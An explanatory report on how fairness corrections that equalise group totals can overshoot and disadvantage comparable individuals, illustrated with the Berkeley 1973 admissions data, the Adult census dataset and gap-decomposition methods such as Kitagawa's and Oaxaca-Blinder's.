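# Reverse discrimination caused by fairness corrections that ignore legitimate explanations

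## Group gaps and their possible explanations

A fairness correction changes a decision process, such as a pay scale or a program that screens job applicants, to close a gap in outcomes between groups. These gaps often have more than one cause. Part of a pay gap between men and women may come from unfair treatment, and part from a difference that people accept as a reason for different pay, such as hours worked. A correction that closes the whole gap removes both parts, so members of the group that used to do better can then be treated worse than comparable members of the other group. Computer scientists who study automated decisions call this reverse discrimination.

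*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates the problem with the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers use to test programs that predict income. The women in it had lower incomes on average than the men, but they also worked fewer hours, 36.4 a week against 42.4. Suppose a company trained a program on these records to set salaries, then adjusted it until men and women received the same average salary. A man would then receive less than a woman who worked the same number of hours. The paper accepts that part of the gap in such records comes from discrimination, and argues that a correction should remove only that part.

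### Basic terms

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that a decision-maker may not use to make decisions. An *explanatory attribute* is a factor, such as working hours, that is correlated with the sensitive attribute and counts as a legitimate reason for different outcomes. Data can show whether a factor is correlated with the sensitive attribute and carries information about the outcome, but not whether it is legitimate, so Žliobaitė and colleagues left that choice to the law or to experts in the field. For example, the family relationship column in the Adult records, with values such as "husband" and "wife", statistically accounts for a large share of the income gap between the sexes, but only because it nearly restates each person's sex.

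Deleting the sensitive attribute does not solve the problem, because other attributes can stand in for it. If people of different races live in different districts, a lender that ignores race but uses postcodes may still disadvantage applicants of one race, which is called *redlining*. Postcodes may also carry relevant information about local property prices, so deleting them too would make the lender's decisions less accurate.

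*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires groups to have the same rate of favourable outcomes. If an employer accepts 10% of male applicants, it must accept 10% of female applicants. *Conditional statistical parity* requires equal rates only among people with the same value of the explanatory attribute. If that attribute is education, the employer must accept equal shares of the men and women at each level of education, but the overall shares may differ. In the hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), many of the male applicants are highly educated and experienced, but only a few of the women are. An employer who treats equally qualified people alike will then accept a larger share of the men.

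A process that meets the conditional requirement also meets the unconditional one if the two groups have the same mix of education levels. If the mix differs and education affects who gets the job, an employer cannot in general meet both. The *explained part* of a gap is what would remain if people with the same value of the explanatory attribute received the same treatment, and the *unexplained part* is the rest. Žliobaitė and colleagues measured discrimination by the unexplained part.

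The unconditional version remains common. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), practitioners and legal frameworks widely use statistical parity to judge predictions when there is no objective record of the right answer. In hiring and admissions, for example, there is often no record of which applicants deserved a place.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973

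The best-known case of a misleading group gap is older than automated decisions. For the fall quarter of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided 12,763 applications for graduate study, admitting about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) pointed out that nobody sued the university over these figures, although many textbooks say someone did. The statistician Peter Bickel told the *Wall Street Journal* that the university asked him to examine the data because an associate dean feared a lawsuit.

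Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, first examined the totals. If sex had made no difference, and if men and women had applied to the same fields, about 277 more women would have been admitted. Chance alone was very unlikely to produce a shortfall that large. Because each department's faculty made most of the decisions, they then looked for the departments responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, for a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, for a combined shortfall of 64 men.

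Even these few departments were weaker evidence than they looked. Considered alone, the result in the department with the strongest bias against women would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000. But across 85 departments, the chance of at least one result that extreme is about 6%.

The shortfall in women admitted came from differences in where men and women applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. The departments that attracted many women tended to be hard for both men and women to enter. A group's overall admission rate is an average of the departments' rates, weighted by how many members of that group applied to each department, so the women's average gave more weight to departments with low rates.

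Bickel and colleagues showed the mechanism with an invented university with two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each. Social warfare receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each. Although both departments treat the sexes identically, the university as a whole admits 45% of men (250 of 550) and 38% of women (250 of 650).

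Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a difference between groups in pooled data disappears or reverses when the data are split into subgroups. The name dates from 1972. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, quoted in Wikipedia's *Simpson's paradox*, considers it a poor name because the two views of the data do not contradict each other. At Berkeley, too, both sets of figures were correct. The campus totals covered all applicants, while the departmental rates compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Only the departmental rates bear directly on whether admissions committees treated women worse.

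Bickel and colleagues calculated a single figure for the campus without the error by multiplying each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there and adding the results. By this count, Berkeley should have admitted about 1,433 women in 1973. It admitted 1,493, a surplus of 60 that would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The same calculation for 1969 to 1972 gave differences between four women too few and 25 too many, all within the range of chance. They found a small bias in favour of women in 1973 and little sign of bias in either direction before that.

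The figures for six large departments, which DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* takes from a statistics textbook, make the reversal visible:

| Department | Women as a share of applicants | Share of women admitted | Share of men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 82% | 62% |
| B | 4% | 68% | 63% |
| C | 65% | 34% | 37% |
| D | 47% | 35% | 33% |
| E | 67% | 24% | 28% |
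| F | 48% | 7% | 6% |

(The first figure for department A assumes 825 male applicants, not the 835 printed on DePaul's page, because the combined total of 4,526 applicants requires 825.) Together these departments admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. A University of Pennsylvania mathematics page recalculates the two rates as if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's advantage comes from department A, to which few women applied. In the other five, the differences are five percentage points or less and almost cancel out. It is therefore safer to read the table as showing no general bias against women than as showing bias against men.

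Bickel and colleagues acknowledged most of the analysis's limits. They assumed that the men and women who applied to a given field were equally qualified, and had no practical way to test this. A campus-wide figure can also hide unfairness, because departments that favour men can cancel out departments that favour women. From 1969 to 1973, two units admitted fewer women than chance would easily explain, and two admitted fewer men than it would. Fair admissions committees also did not mean that women had had a fair chance earlier in life. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded, poorly funded fields, which leaves open whether choice of department is itself a fair explanation for the gap.

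Acting on the totals alone can do damage. Bickel and colleagues noted that federal agencies would have felt justified in withholding research money from Berkeley because of the pooled table, and that the loss would have hurt women students as well as men. An order to equalise the totals would have caused a different problem. Suppose the invented university had to admit equal shares of men and women overall, while machismatics remained the easier department to enter. At least one department would then have to admit women at a higher rate than men, although both departments had treated men and women equally before.

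### How the idea entered computer science

Classifiers are programs that learn from past decisions how to sort new cases, such as which loans to grant or refuse. They tend to repeat any bias in those decisions, and researchers began to worry about this in the late 2000s. The first remedies aimed at statistical parity, which requires decisions to be statistically independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, altered a common type of classifier to meet this requirement. Under this definition, any difference between the acceptance rates of men and women counted as discrimination.

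Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders objected to this definition in 2011. They argued that these methods, several of which Kamiran and Calders had helped to design, "tend to overshoot" because they treat every difference between groups as something to remove. They cited the Berkeley study, where the choice of programme explained the gap. Social scientists had long compared like with like to measure discrimination in past decisions. The 2011 paper applied the comparison to the design of future decisions, where a wrong measure leads the designer to change how the program treats people.

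Two years later, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) published a longer version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. It used education as its main example and replaced the earlier paper's term "bad" discrimination with "illegal" discrimination. The method does not support this stronger term, because it calculates only the part of a gap that a chosen factor does not explain, and whether that part is illegal depends on the law.

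*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) brought the working-hours example to a wider audience and listed "explainable discrimination" as a separate type. The survey attributes men's higher earnings in the Adult dataset to women working fewer hours, as if hours accounted for the entire gap, but the 2011 paper found that hours account for only some of it. The survey also repeats the story of the Berkeley lawsuit. A later survey, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), reuses both the working-hours example and the contrast with "husband" and "wife".

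*Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point in statistical terms. It treats working hours as a confounding variable, by which it means a factor that helps to predict both a person's group and their outcome. Comparing men's and women's salaries without accounting for hours therefore gives a biased estimate of the effect of sex itself. On this view, the overshoot begins as a measurement error, and a correction based on that error results in unequal treatment.

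### Two meanings of "reverse discrimination"

In politics and law, "reverse discrimination" usually means deliberate preference for a disadvantaged group, most often in hiring or university admissions, which differs from its meaning in this report. Critics of affirmative action use the phrase as an accusation. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Allan Bakke, a white applicant rejected by a medical school that reserved places for minority applicants. Defenders often grant that such programmes treat people differently but argue that the purpose justifies it. The philosopher Alan Goldman, for example, held that more equal opportunities in the long run could justify short-term departures from the principle of non-discrimination.

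Žliobaitė and colleagues used the phrase "reverse discrimination" for an outcome that can occur without anyone intending it. The designers of a correction want equal treatment, but they measure it by group totals and leave out a factor that affects those totals. Their correction then goes beyond equal treatment of comparable people, and the excess is called the *overshoot*. The usual argument for affirmative action defends a choice to accept some harm for the sake of a benefit. It needs further support to apply here, because the harm may have gone unnoticed.

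The line between deliberate and unintended reverse discrimination can blur. An employer may know that hours differ and still equalise average pay, perhaps believing that women work shorter hours because of unfair treatment. That policy is deliberate, so the arguments about deliberate preference apply to it. The discussion below covers the unintended kind, which results from a correction that leaves out a relevant factor.

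## How equal averages produce unequal treatment

### Equal average pay for different hours

Žliobaitė and colleagues imagined a correction that gives the men and women in the Adult data the same average salary, say $20,000 a year. They did not calculate the resulting pay rates, but these follow from the average hours in their table. Women worked 36.4 hours a week on average, so $20,000 a year comes to about $549 for each weekly hour. Men worked 42.4 hours, so the same salary comes to about $472, which makes the women's rate 16.5% higher.

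The effect on individual workers depends on how the company adjusts its pay scale. If pay rises in proportion to hours within each sex, a woman who works 40 hours a week earns about $21,980 and a man who works 40 hours earns about $18,870. The company could instead start from a single rate for everyone, then add a flat amount to every woman's salary and subtract one from every man's. To reach equal averages of $20,000, it would need to pay each woman about $2,970 more than a man with the same hours.

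If men and women were paid the same hourly rate, women's average pay would be about 86% of men's, because their average hours were 86% of men's. If hours are a legitimate reason for different pay, a correction should leave that difference in place. Suppose a company pays men $20,000 on average and women $15,000. Raising the women's average to about $17,170 would equalize the hourly rates and remove the unfair part of the gap. Raising it to $20,000 would overshoot by about $2,830 and give women a higher hourly rate than men.

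The percentage depends on the difference in hours, not on the salary chosen. That difference is now smaller in the United States, where men averaged 40.1 hours a week in 2025 and women 36.2, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked*. At those hours, equal average salaries would give women an hourly rate 10.8% higher than men's.

### The income column in the Adult table

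The table in the 2011 paper also has a column mistakenly headed "annual income (K$)", with figures of 10.9 for women, 30.4 for men and 23.9 for everyone. These figures are actually the percentages of people who earned more than $50,000. If they were thousands of dollars, the average woman would have earned little more than a third of what the average man earned.

According to the dataset's official page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the records come from the 1994 census database and show only whether each person's income was above $50,000, so nobody can calculate an average salary from them. A copy of the original notes, the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, lists the share of people above $50,000 as 23.93%, which matches the table's overall figure.

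The figures for each sex match too. Kamiran and Calders, who also co-wrote the 2011 paper, used the same dataset in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). They counted 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and found a difference of 19.45 percentage points between the shares of men and women with high incomes. The shares of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women differ by 19.5 points, and their average, weighted by the numbers of men and women, is 23.9%. Roy, Rizou and colleagues, in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025), likewise found that the women's share was about 0.36 times the men's.

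The mistake does not affect the pay calculation above, which uses only hours, but it limits what the data can show about pay. Women in the dataset were much less likely than men to earn over $50,000, but how much their average pay differed is unknown. The 36% and the 86% are not comparable because a modest difference in average pay can produce a large difference in the share of people above a high threshold.

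### Equal admission rates in two programmes

The same problem arises when the outcome is a yes-or-no decision. Žliobaitė and colleagues invented a university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine admits 20% of its applicants and computer science admits 40%, whatever their sex. Medicine receives applications from 800 women and 200 men, and the rest apply to computer science. The university therefore admits 24% of women and 36% of men, and the choice of programme explains the whole 12-point gap.

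Suppose the university must now admit 30% of each sex. The simplest way is to raise women's admission rate by six points in each programme and lower men's by six points:

| Programme | Women applying | Men applying | Rate before, both sexes | Women's rate after | Men's rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 200 | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| Computer science | 200 | 800 | 40% | 46% | 34% |

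The university still admits 600 people, but 60 places have moved from men to women. This removes men's 12-point lead in the overall admission rate, but puts them 12 points behind women within each programme. A woman who applies to medicine now has almost twice a man's chance of admission.

This follows from the definition of the two parts. The total gap (D_all) is the sum of the explained part (D_expl) and the unexplained part (D_bad). If a correction forces the total to zero, the unexplained part must equal the explained part with its sign reversed:

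D_all = D_expl + D_bad = 0, so D_bad = −D_expl

The explained part stays the same size as long as each programme's average rate (the midpoint between its rates for men and women) does not change. In the example, the midpoints are 20% and 40% both before and after the correction.

The correction leads to the same final rates even if the original decisions discriminated against women. Suppose medicine had admitted 22% of men and 18% of women, and computer science 42% of men and 38% of women. Overall, 38% of men and 22% of women would have been admitted. Moving both totals to 30% by equal shifts lowers men's rates by eight points and raises women's by eight, which produces exactly the rates in the table. The correction replaces a four-point disadvantage for women in each program with a 12-point disadvantage for men. Evidence of past discrimination in admissions is therefore a reason to correct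 the decisions, but it does not by itself make equal totals the right target.

The overshoot can be larger if the number of places is fixed. The equal shifts in the table increase medicine's intake from 200 to 236 and cut computer science's from 400 to 364. Suppose instead that both programmes must keep their original size and have the same gap between the sexes. To reach equal totals, medicine would have to admit 23.75% of women and 5% of men, and computer science 55% of women and 36.25% of men. Men would then be almost 19 points behind in each programme. The overshoot grows because the midpoint rates are further apart than before, which increases the explained part.

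The overshoot does not have to fall evenly across programmes, because equal overall admission rates determine only a weighted average of the gaps within them. The university could admit 20% of both sexes to medicine, and 52% of women but only 28% of men to computer science. It would then admit 26.4% of each sex overall. Men would be admitted to medicine at the same rate as women, but to computer science at a rate 24 points lower. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early criticism of statistical parity, warned that parity for a group does not imply parity for subsets of it.

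Roy and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset to meet statistical parity, and it predicted high incomes for 25.94% of women and 27.92% of men. But it did not correct the imbalance against women in occupations where most men had high incomes, such as executive and managerial work. Similar overall rates therefore do not show whether men and women in the same occupation receive similar predictions, or which sex is behind in a given occupation.

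### When the overshoot occurs

Removing the whole gap in outcomes between men and women overshoots only if some factor explains part of that gap. For a factor to explain any of the gap, men and women must differ on it, and it must affect outcomes among people of the same sex.

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this with simulated applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women, who were given random test scores. In one version, both programmes set the same standard but the decisions favoured men. Even if choice of programme depended strongly on sex, it explained none of the gap, so removing the whole gap would have been correct. The Adult data provide an example of the other condition. Race is almost unrelated to sex in those data, so it explains almost none of the income gap between men and women, even if race is related to income.

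Even when a factor meets both conditions, its effects can cancel out if it has more than two values. For example, women might apply more often than men to both the most and the least selective departments. The explained part could then be zero even though men and women chose differently and departments had different admission rates.

Reverse discrimination also requires that the correction leave the explanatory factor with some influence on the outcome. The university could reach equal totals without treating comparable applicants differently if each programme admitted 30% of its applicants, but medicine would then have to take 50% more students and computer science 25% fewer. A company could pay everyone $20,000 regardless of hours, but then nobody would earn more for working longer. Such policies avoid reverse discrimination by removing the differences in outcome that the explanatory attribute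 was supposed to justify.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes private health insurance in Ireland, where everyone on the same plan pays the same premium whatever their health or risk. People with the same risk therefore pay the same, but lower-risk people subsidise higher-risk people. If an insurer instead let premiums rise with risk and only forced the averages for men and women to match, the lower-risk sex would subsidise the higher-risk sex. A member of the lower-risk sex would then pay more than an equally risky member of the other sex.

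### How large it is, and which group loses

With two programmes, the explained part is the difference between the shares of men and women who apply to the easier programme, multiplied by the difference between the programmes' admission rates. In the example, 80% of men and 20% of women apply to computer science, a difference of 60 points, and the admission rates differ by 20 points. The product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 points. Changing either difference changes the disadvantage for men after equal shifts:

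| Women applying to medicine | Men applying to medicine | Medicine's rate | Computer science's rate | Men's disadvantage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 12 points |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 4 points |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 40% | None |
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 30% | None |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 18 points |

Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They measured how strongly each factor was related to sex and to income, and factors with stronger relationships tended to explain more of the gap. In the Adult data, marital status and family relationship explained especially large shares. In the 2001 Dutch census, many factors were only weakly related to sex, so they explained much less of the gap.

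A factor can explain much of the difference in outcomes between groups without being a good explanation. In the Adult data, seeking the largest possible overshoot would mean relying on factors such as family relationship, which gives nearly the same information as a person's sex.

The group that loses from equal totals is the one better placed on the explanatory attribute, which can be the group that people expect the correction to help. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, gave an invented example of a lender that approves 50% of both male and female applicants:

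| Income level | Share of men | Share of women | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The overall approval rates match, but women's rate is 20 points lower than men's at every income level. If the lender used the midpoint rates of 70%, 50% and 30% for both sexes, it would approve 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Equalizing the overall rates cancels the advantage that women's higher incomes would give them. An auditor who checked only the overall rates would miss the gap at each income level.

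Forcing equal overall admission rates can even make existing discrimination worse. In another simulation by Žliobaitė and colleagues, medicine admitted 25% of men and 15% of women, while computer science admitted 45% of men and 35% of women. When very few women applied to medicine, the university admitted a larger share of women than of men overall, so equalising the overall rates would have increased the disadvantage women already faced within the programmes.

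Suppose women's admission rate is ten points below men's in each programme, and 10% of women and 90% of men apply to medicine. The university then admits 33% of women and 27% of men overall. A correction based on these totals would treat men as the disadvantaged group. To bring both totals to 30%, it would lower women's rate in each programme by three points and raise men's by three, widening women's disadvantage from ten points to 16.

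## Separating the explained from the unexplained part of a gap

A correction that removes only the unfair part of a gap needs an estimate of its size. Žliobaitė and colleagues gave three formulas for this, written for a yes-or-no decision such as admission. The total gap is the difference between the acceptance rates of men and women:

D_all = P(+|m) − P(+|f)

P stands for a share of people, "+" for acceptance, m for men and f for women. The vertical bar means "among", so P(+|m) is the share of men who gained a place. The explained part is:

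D_expl = Σ_i [P(e_i|m) − P(e_i|f)] × P*(+|e_i)

The symbols e_1, e_2 and so on are the possible values of the explanatory attribute, such as the programmes at a university, and Σ_i means adding up the results for all of them. P(e_i|m) is the share of men who applied to programme i. P*(+|e_i) is the *reference rate*, the share of applicants that programme i would have accepted if it had treated men and women alike. The sum is the gap that equal treatment would have left. The unexplained part is the remainder:

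D_bad = D_all − D_expl

Most of these quantities come from counting applications and acceptances. The reference rate cannot be calculated this way because the programmes may not have treated men and women alike. The analyst has to estimate it, and the estimate determines how much of the gap counts as explained.

### A university that favours men

In the paper's second example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the same two programmes as before, but both programmes now favour men:

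| Programme | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The total gap is 22 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues took the midpoint of the men's and women's rates in each programme as the reference rate, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained part is then:

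(0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = −0.12 + 0.24 = 0.12

Different choices of programme explain 12 points of the gap, which leaves 10 unexplained. This matches the 10-point advantage that men have within each programme. A correction that removed only the unexplained part would result in overall acceptance rates of 24% for women and 36% for men.

### Choosing the reference rate

The obvious alternative to the midpoint is the *pooled rate*, the share of a programme's applicants, men and women together, who were accepted. Medicine accepted 170 of 1,000 applicants, or 17%, and computer science accepted 430 of 1,000, or 43%. (The paper gives the second figure as 440, or 44%, but its own table adds up to 430.) With pooled rates, the explained part rises to 0.6 × 0.26, or 15.6 points, and the unexplained part falls to 6.4 points, even though the acceptance rate in each programme is 10 points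 higher for men than for women.

The difference arises because a pooled rate gives more weight to the sex with more applicants. Women were four-fifths of the applicants to medicine, so their unfairly low rate pulls the pooled rate down from 20% to 17%. Men were four-fifths of the applicants to computer science, and their unfairly high rate pulls the pooled rate up from 40% to 43%. Part of the bias against women therefore looks like an effect of medicine being harder to enter, and 3.6 points of the gap move from the unexplained to the explained part.

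Žliobaitė and colleagues warned that a model trained to match the pooled rates would make this shift permanent. It would accept 17% of both sexes in medicine and 43% of both in computer science, so comparing the sexes within either programme would show no bias. But overall, 22.2% of women and 37.8% of men would get in, a gap of 15.6 points, compared with 12 under the midpoint rates. They treat this as a form of redlining, with the choice of programme standing in for sex.

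Using the midpoint between men's and women's acceptance rates as the fair rate assumes a particular model of discrimination. A committee scores each candidate on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a cut-off. If the men and women in a programme are equally capable, and about as many candidates score just above the cut-off as just below it, the bias raises the men's rate about as much as it lowers the women's, so the fair rate lies halfway between them. The midpoint works well in the paper's simulations because the scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Real scores often are not, and real bias may affect only one sex. If a committee marks women down but judges men correctly, the men's rate is the fair one.

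Pooled rates are easier to justify when the number of places is fixed. Žliobaitė and colleagues distinguished between decisions in which everyone who qualifies succeeds, such as loans and salary levels, and decisions in which candidates compete for a set number of places, such as scholarships, jobs and university admissions. They used the midpoint because it suits the first kind. But if medicine has exactly 170 places and the sexes are equally capable, an unbiased committee would accept 17% of each, and ending the bias would shrink the overall gap by only 6.4 points. They say university admissions are usually of the second kind, so the midpoint is an awkward fit for their main example. The better rate for that example depends on whether 170 was a real limit on places or only the number of people accepted after the committee had marked women down.

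In this example, using only the men's rates or only the women's rates gives the same answer as the midpoint, because men are 10 points ahead in both programmes. That is not true in general. Suppose medicine accepts 20% of both sexes, while computer science accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. With the same applications as before, the total gap is again 22 points, but its division depends heavily on the reference rate:

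| Reference rate | Medicine | Computer science | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 20% | 50% | 18 points | 4 points |
| Women's | 20% | 30% | 6 points | 16 points |
| Midpoint | 20% | 40% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Pooled | 20% | 46% | 15.6 points | 6.4 points |

With the men's rates, the unexplained part is what women lose on average by not being judged as men are. It is small because few women apply to computer science, the only programme that treats them worse. With the women's rates, the unexplained part is what men gain on average by not being judged as women are, which is larger because most men apply to computer science. If the right figure was 4 points, a university that removed 16 would overcorrect by 12, even though it had allowed for choice of programme.

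### Discrimination hidden by the totals

The formulas also detect discrimination when the overall acceptance rates favour the group being discriminated against, as in the earlier case where few women applied to medicine. The paper's second example shows this if the acceptance rates stay the same but the applications are swapped, so that 200 women and 800 men apply to medicine while 800 women and 200 men apply to computer science. The university then accepts 31% of women and 29% of men, although women's acceptance rate is still 10 percentage points lower than men's in each programme.

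The total gap, men's rate minus women's, is −2 points. Women now apply mostly to the easier programme, so under equal treatment their rate would be 12 points higher than men's, which makes the explained part −12 points. Subtracting −12 from −2 leaves an unexplained part of +10 points, the same disadvantage for women as before. Equalising the total rates by equal shifts would raise that disadvantage to 12 points.

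### Kitagawa's method

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published this way of dividing a gap in "Components of a Difference between Two Rates" in 1955, long before automated decisions. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from one population being older. Kitagawa divided such a difference into a part due to the populations' composition and a part due to different rates among people of the same age, sex or race.

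The link to the 2011 formulas takes one step of algebra. For a single programme, let a and c be the shares of men and women who apply to it, and let b and d be the men's and women's acceptance rates. Then:

ab − cd = (a − c) × (b + d)/2 + (b − d) × (a + c)/2

Adding this up over all programmes gives D_all on the left. The first term on the right becomes D_expl with the midpoint as the reference rate, so the second must be D_bad:

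D_bad = Σ_i [P(+|e_i,m) − P(+|e_i,f)] × [P(e_i|m) + P(e_i|f)]/2

The unexplained part is therefore a weighted average of the gaps within programmes, where each programme's weight is the average of the share of men and the share of women who applied to it. Žliobaitė and colleagues arrived at Kitagawa's formula without citing it.

### The regression version

In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a similar method for wages. Neither knew of Kitagawa's work, according to Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. Their version uses *regression*, which fits a line or formula that predicts an outcome from other factors. The analyst fits one line for men and another for women:

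Men's pay = α_m + β_m × hours

Women's pay = α_f + β_f × hours

Here α is the starting amount and β is the extra pay for each extra hour. If Ȳ stands for average pay, X̄ for average hours and β* for a reference value of β, the gap in average pay is:

Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = (X̄_m − X̄_f)β* + [(α_m − α_f) + X̄_m(β_m − β*) + X̄_f(β* − β_f)]

The first term is the explained part, and the terms in square brackets are the unexplained part. With several factors, such as hours, education and experience, X and β become lists, and the explained part is the sum of each factor's contribution.

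Suppose a company's men work 42 hours a week on average and earn $500 a year for each weekly hour, or $21,000. Its women work 36 hours and earn $2,000 plus $400 for each weekly hour, or $16,400. The gap is $4,600. At the men's hourly rate, the six-hour difference explains $3,000 and leaves $1,600 unexplained. At the women's rate, it explains $2,400 and leaves $2,200 unexplained. Raising women's average pay by the full $4,600 would exceed the unexplained gap by $2,400 to $3,000, depending on which rate is used.

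Kitagawa's method is a special case of this one. In the university example, the analyst replaces hours with a yes-or-no variable for each programme and drops the starting amounts. Each β is then an acceptance rate and each X̄ is the share of a group that applied to a programme, so the first term becomes D_expl. Oaxaca and Sierminska showed that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, every factor is categorical, and both use the same reference. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applied both methods to a change between two periods, added that a close match requires the regression to have a separate variable for every cell in Kitagawa's table. Regression can also use exact hours, but fitting a straight line means assuming that each extra hour adds the same amount to pay.

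Economists have argued about the reference value since the 1970s. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the main candidates: either group's own value, the simple average, an average weighted by group size, and the value from a single regression on both groups. David Neumark proposed the last of these in 1988. It is the regression counterpart of the pooled rate and has the same weakness. In *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010) found that a common pooled method systematically overstates the explained part. They recommended adding group membership to the regression and using its coefficient as a single measure of the unexplained gap. In the paper's second example, a pooled regression that leaves out sex reproduces the 6.4 points, while one that includes sex gives 10.

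### When the reference reverses the conclusion

The choice of reference group can change the direction of a result as well as its size. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared death rates among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of a hospital dataset. They split each gap into explained and unexplained parts twice, once with men as the reference and once with women. With ordinary linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a neural network that is more flexible than linear regression, 76 subsets had a reversal, 19 of them significant.

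In the subset of patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7 points, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Only the first result suggests that the men arrived in a more dangerous condition.

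Quintero and colleagues also examined US labour data, where reversals were rare. One reason they gave is that the group with higher base pay often also gained more from characteristics such as experience, in which case the unexplained part cannot change sign. This was true in 182 of their 400 comparisons. They advised analysts to report the results for both references, because averaging two figures with opposite signs hides the disagreement. In a pay correction, a reversal would change which sex received the raise.

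This can happen in the university example. Suppose 800 women and 200 men apply to medicine, as before, but medicine now accepts 25% of women and 15% of men, while computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. The unexplained part is six points in men's favour if the women's rates are the reference, and six points in women's favour if the men's rates are. If the midpoint is the reference, the unexplained part is zero, even though medicine favours women and computer science favours men.

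### Tests within each programme

Conditional statistical parity would catch this case, because it requires equal rates at every value of the explanatory attribute:

P(+|e_i,m) = P(+|e_i,f) for every i

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to more than two groups and to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as credit tiers. Its score is the largest gap between any two groups, for any outcome, at any value of the explanatory attribute. In the example above, the score is 10 points, because gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. But one unusual result can determine a worst-case score, and such a result is more likely to occur by chance when there are many departments, as at Berkeley.

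A decision process can also pass the test without being fair. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) pointed out in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* that any rule that ignores race gives equal results to people whose other details are identical. A lender that uses only postcodes will therefore pass a test that compares people within the same postcode, however closely postcodes correlate with race. The test also cannot justify the choice of attribute, as *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) stressed.

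*Conditional demographic disparity* also measures the unexplained part of a gap, but it uses a group's shares of the rejected and accepted applicants instead of acceptance rates. It subtracts the group's share of the accepted from its share of the rejected, separately for each value of the explanatory attribute. In the paper's second example, women make up 57.9% of all rejected applicants and 31.7% of all accepted ones, a disparity of 26.2 points. Within medicine the figures are 81.9% and 70.6%, a disparity of 11.3 points, and within computer science they are 22.8% and 16.3%, a disparity of 6.5 points. The average of the two disparities is 8.9 points. Both would be zero if each programme had treated men and women alike.

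These figures cannot be used in place of D_bad. The gap in acceptance rates is 10 points in both programmes, but the disparities differ because they also depend on how many women applied and how many people the programme accepted. The measure reliably shows whether a disadvantage exists and which group it affects, but the size of its value is harder to interpret.

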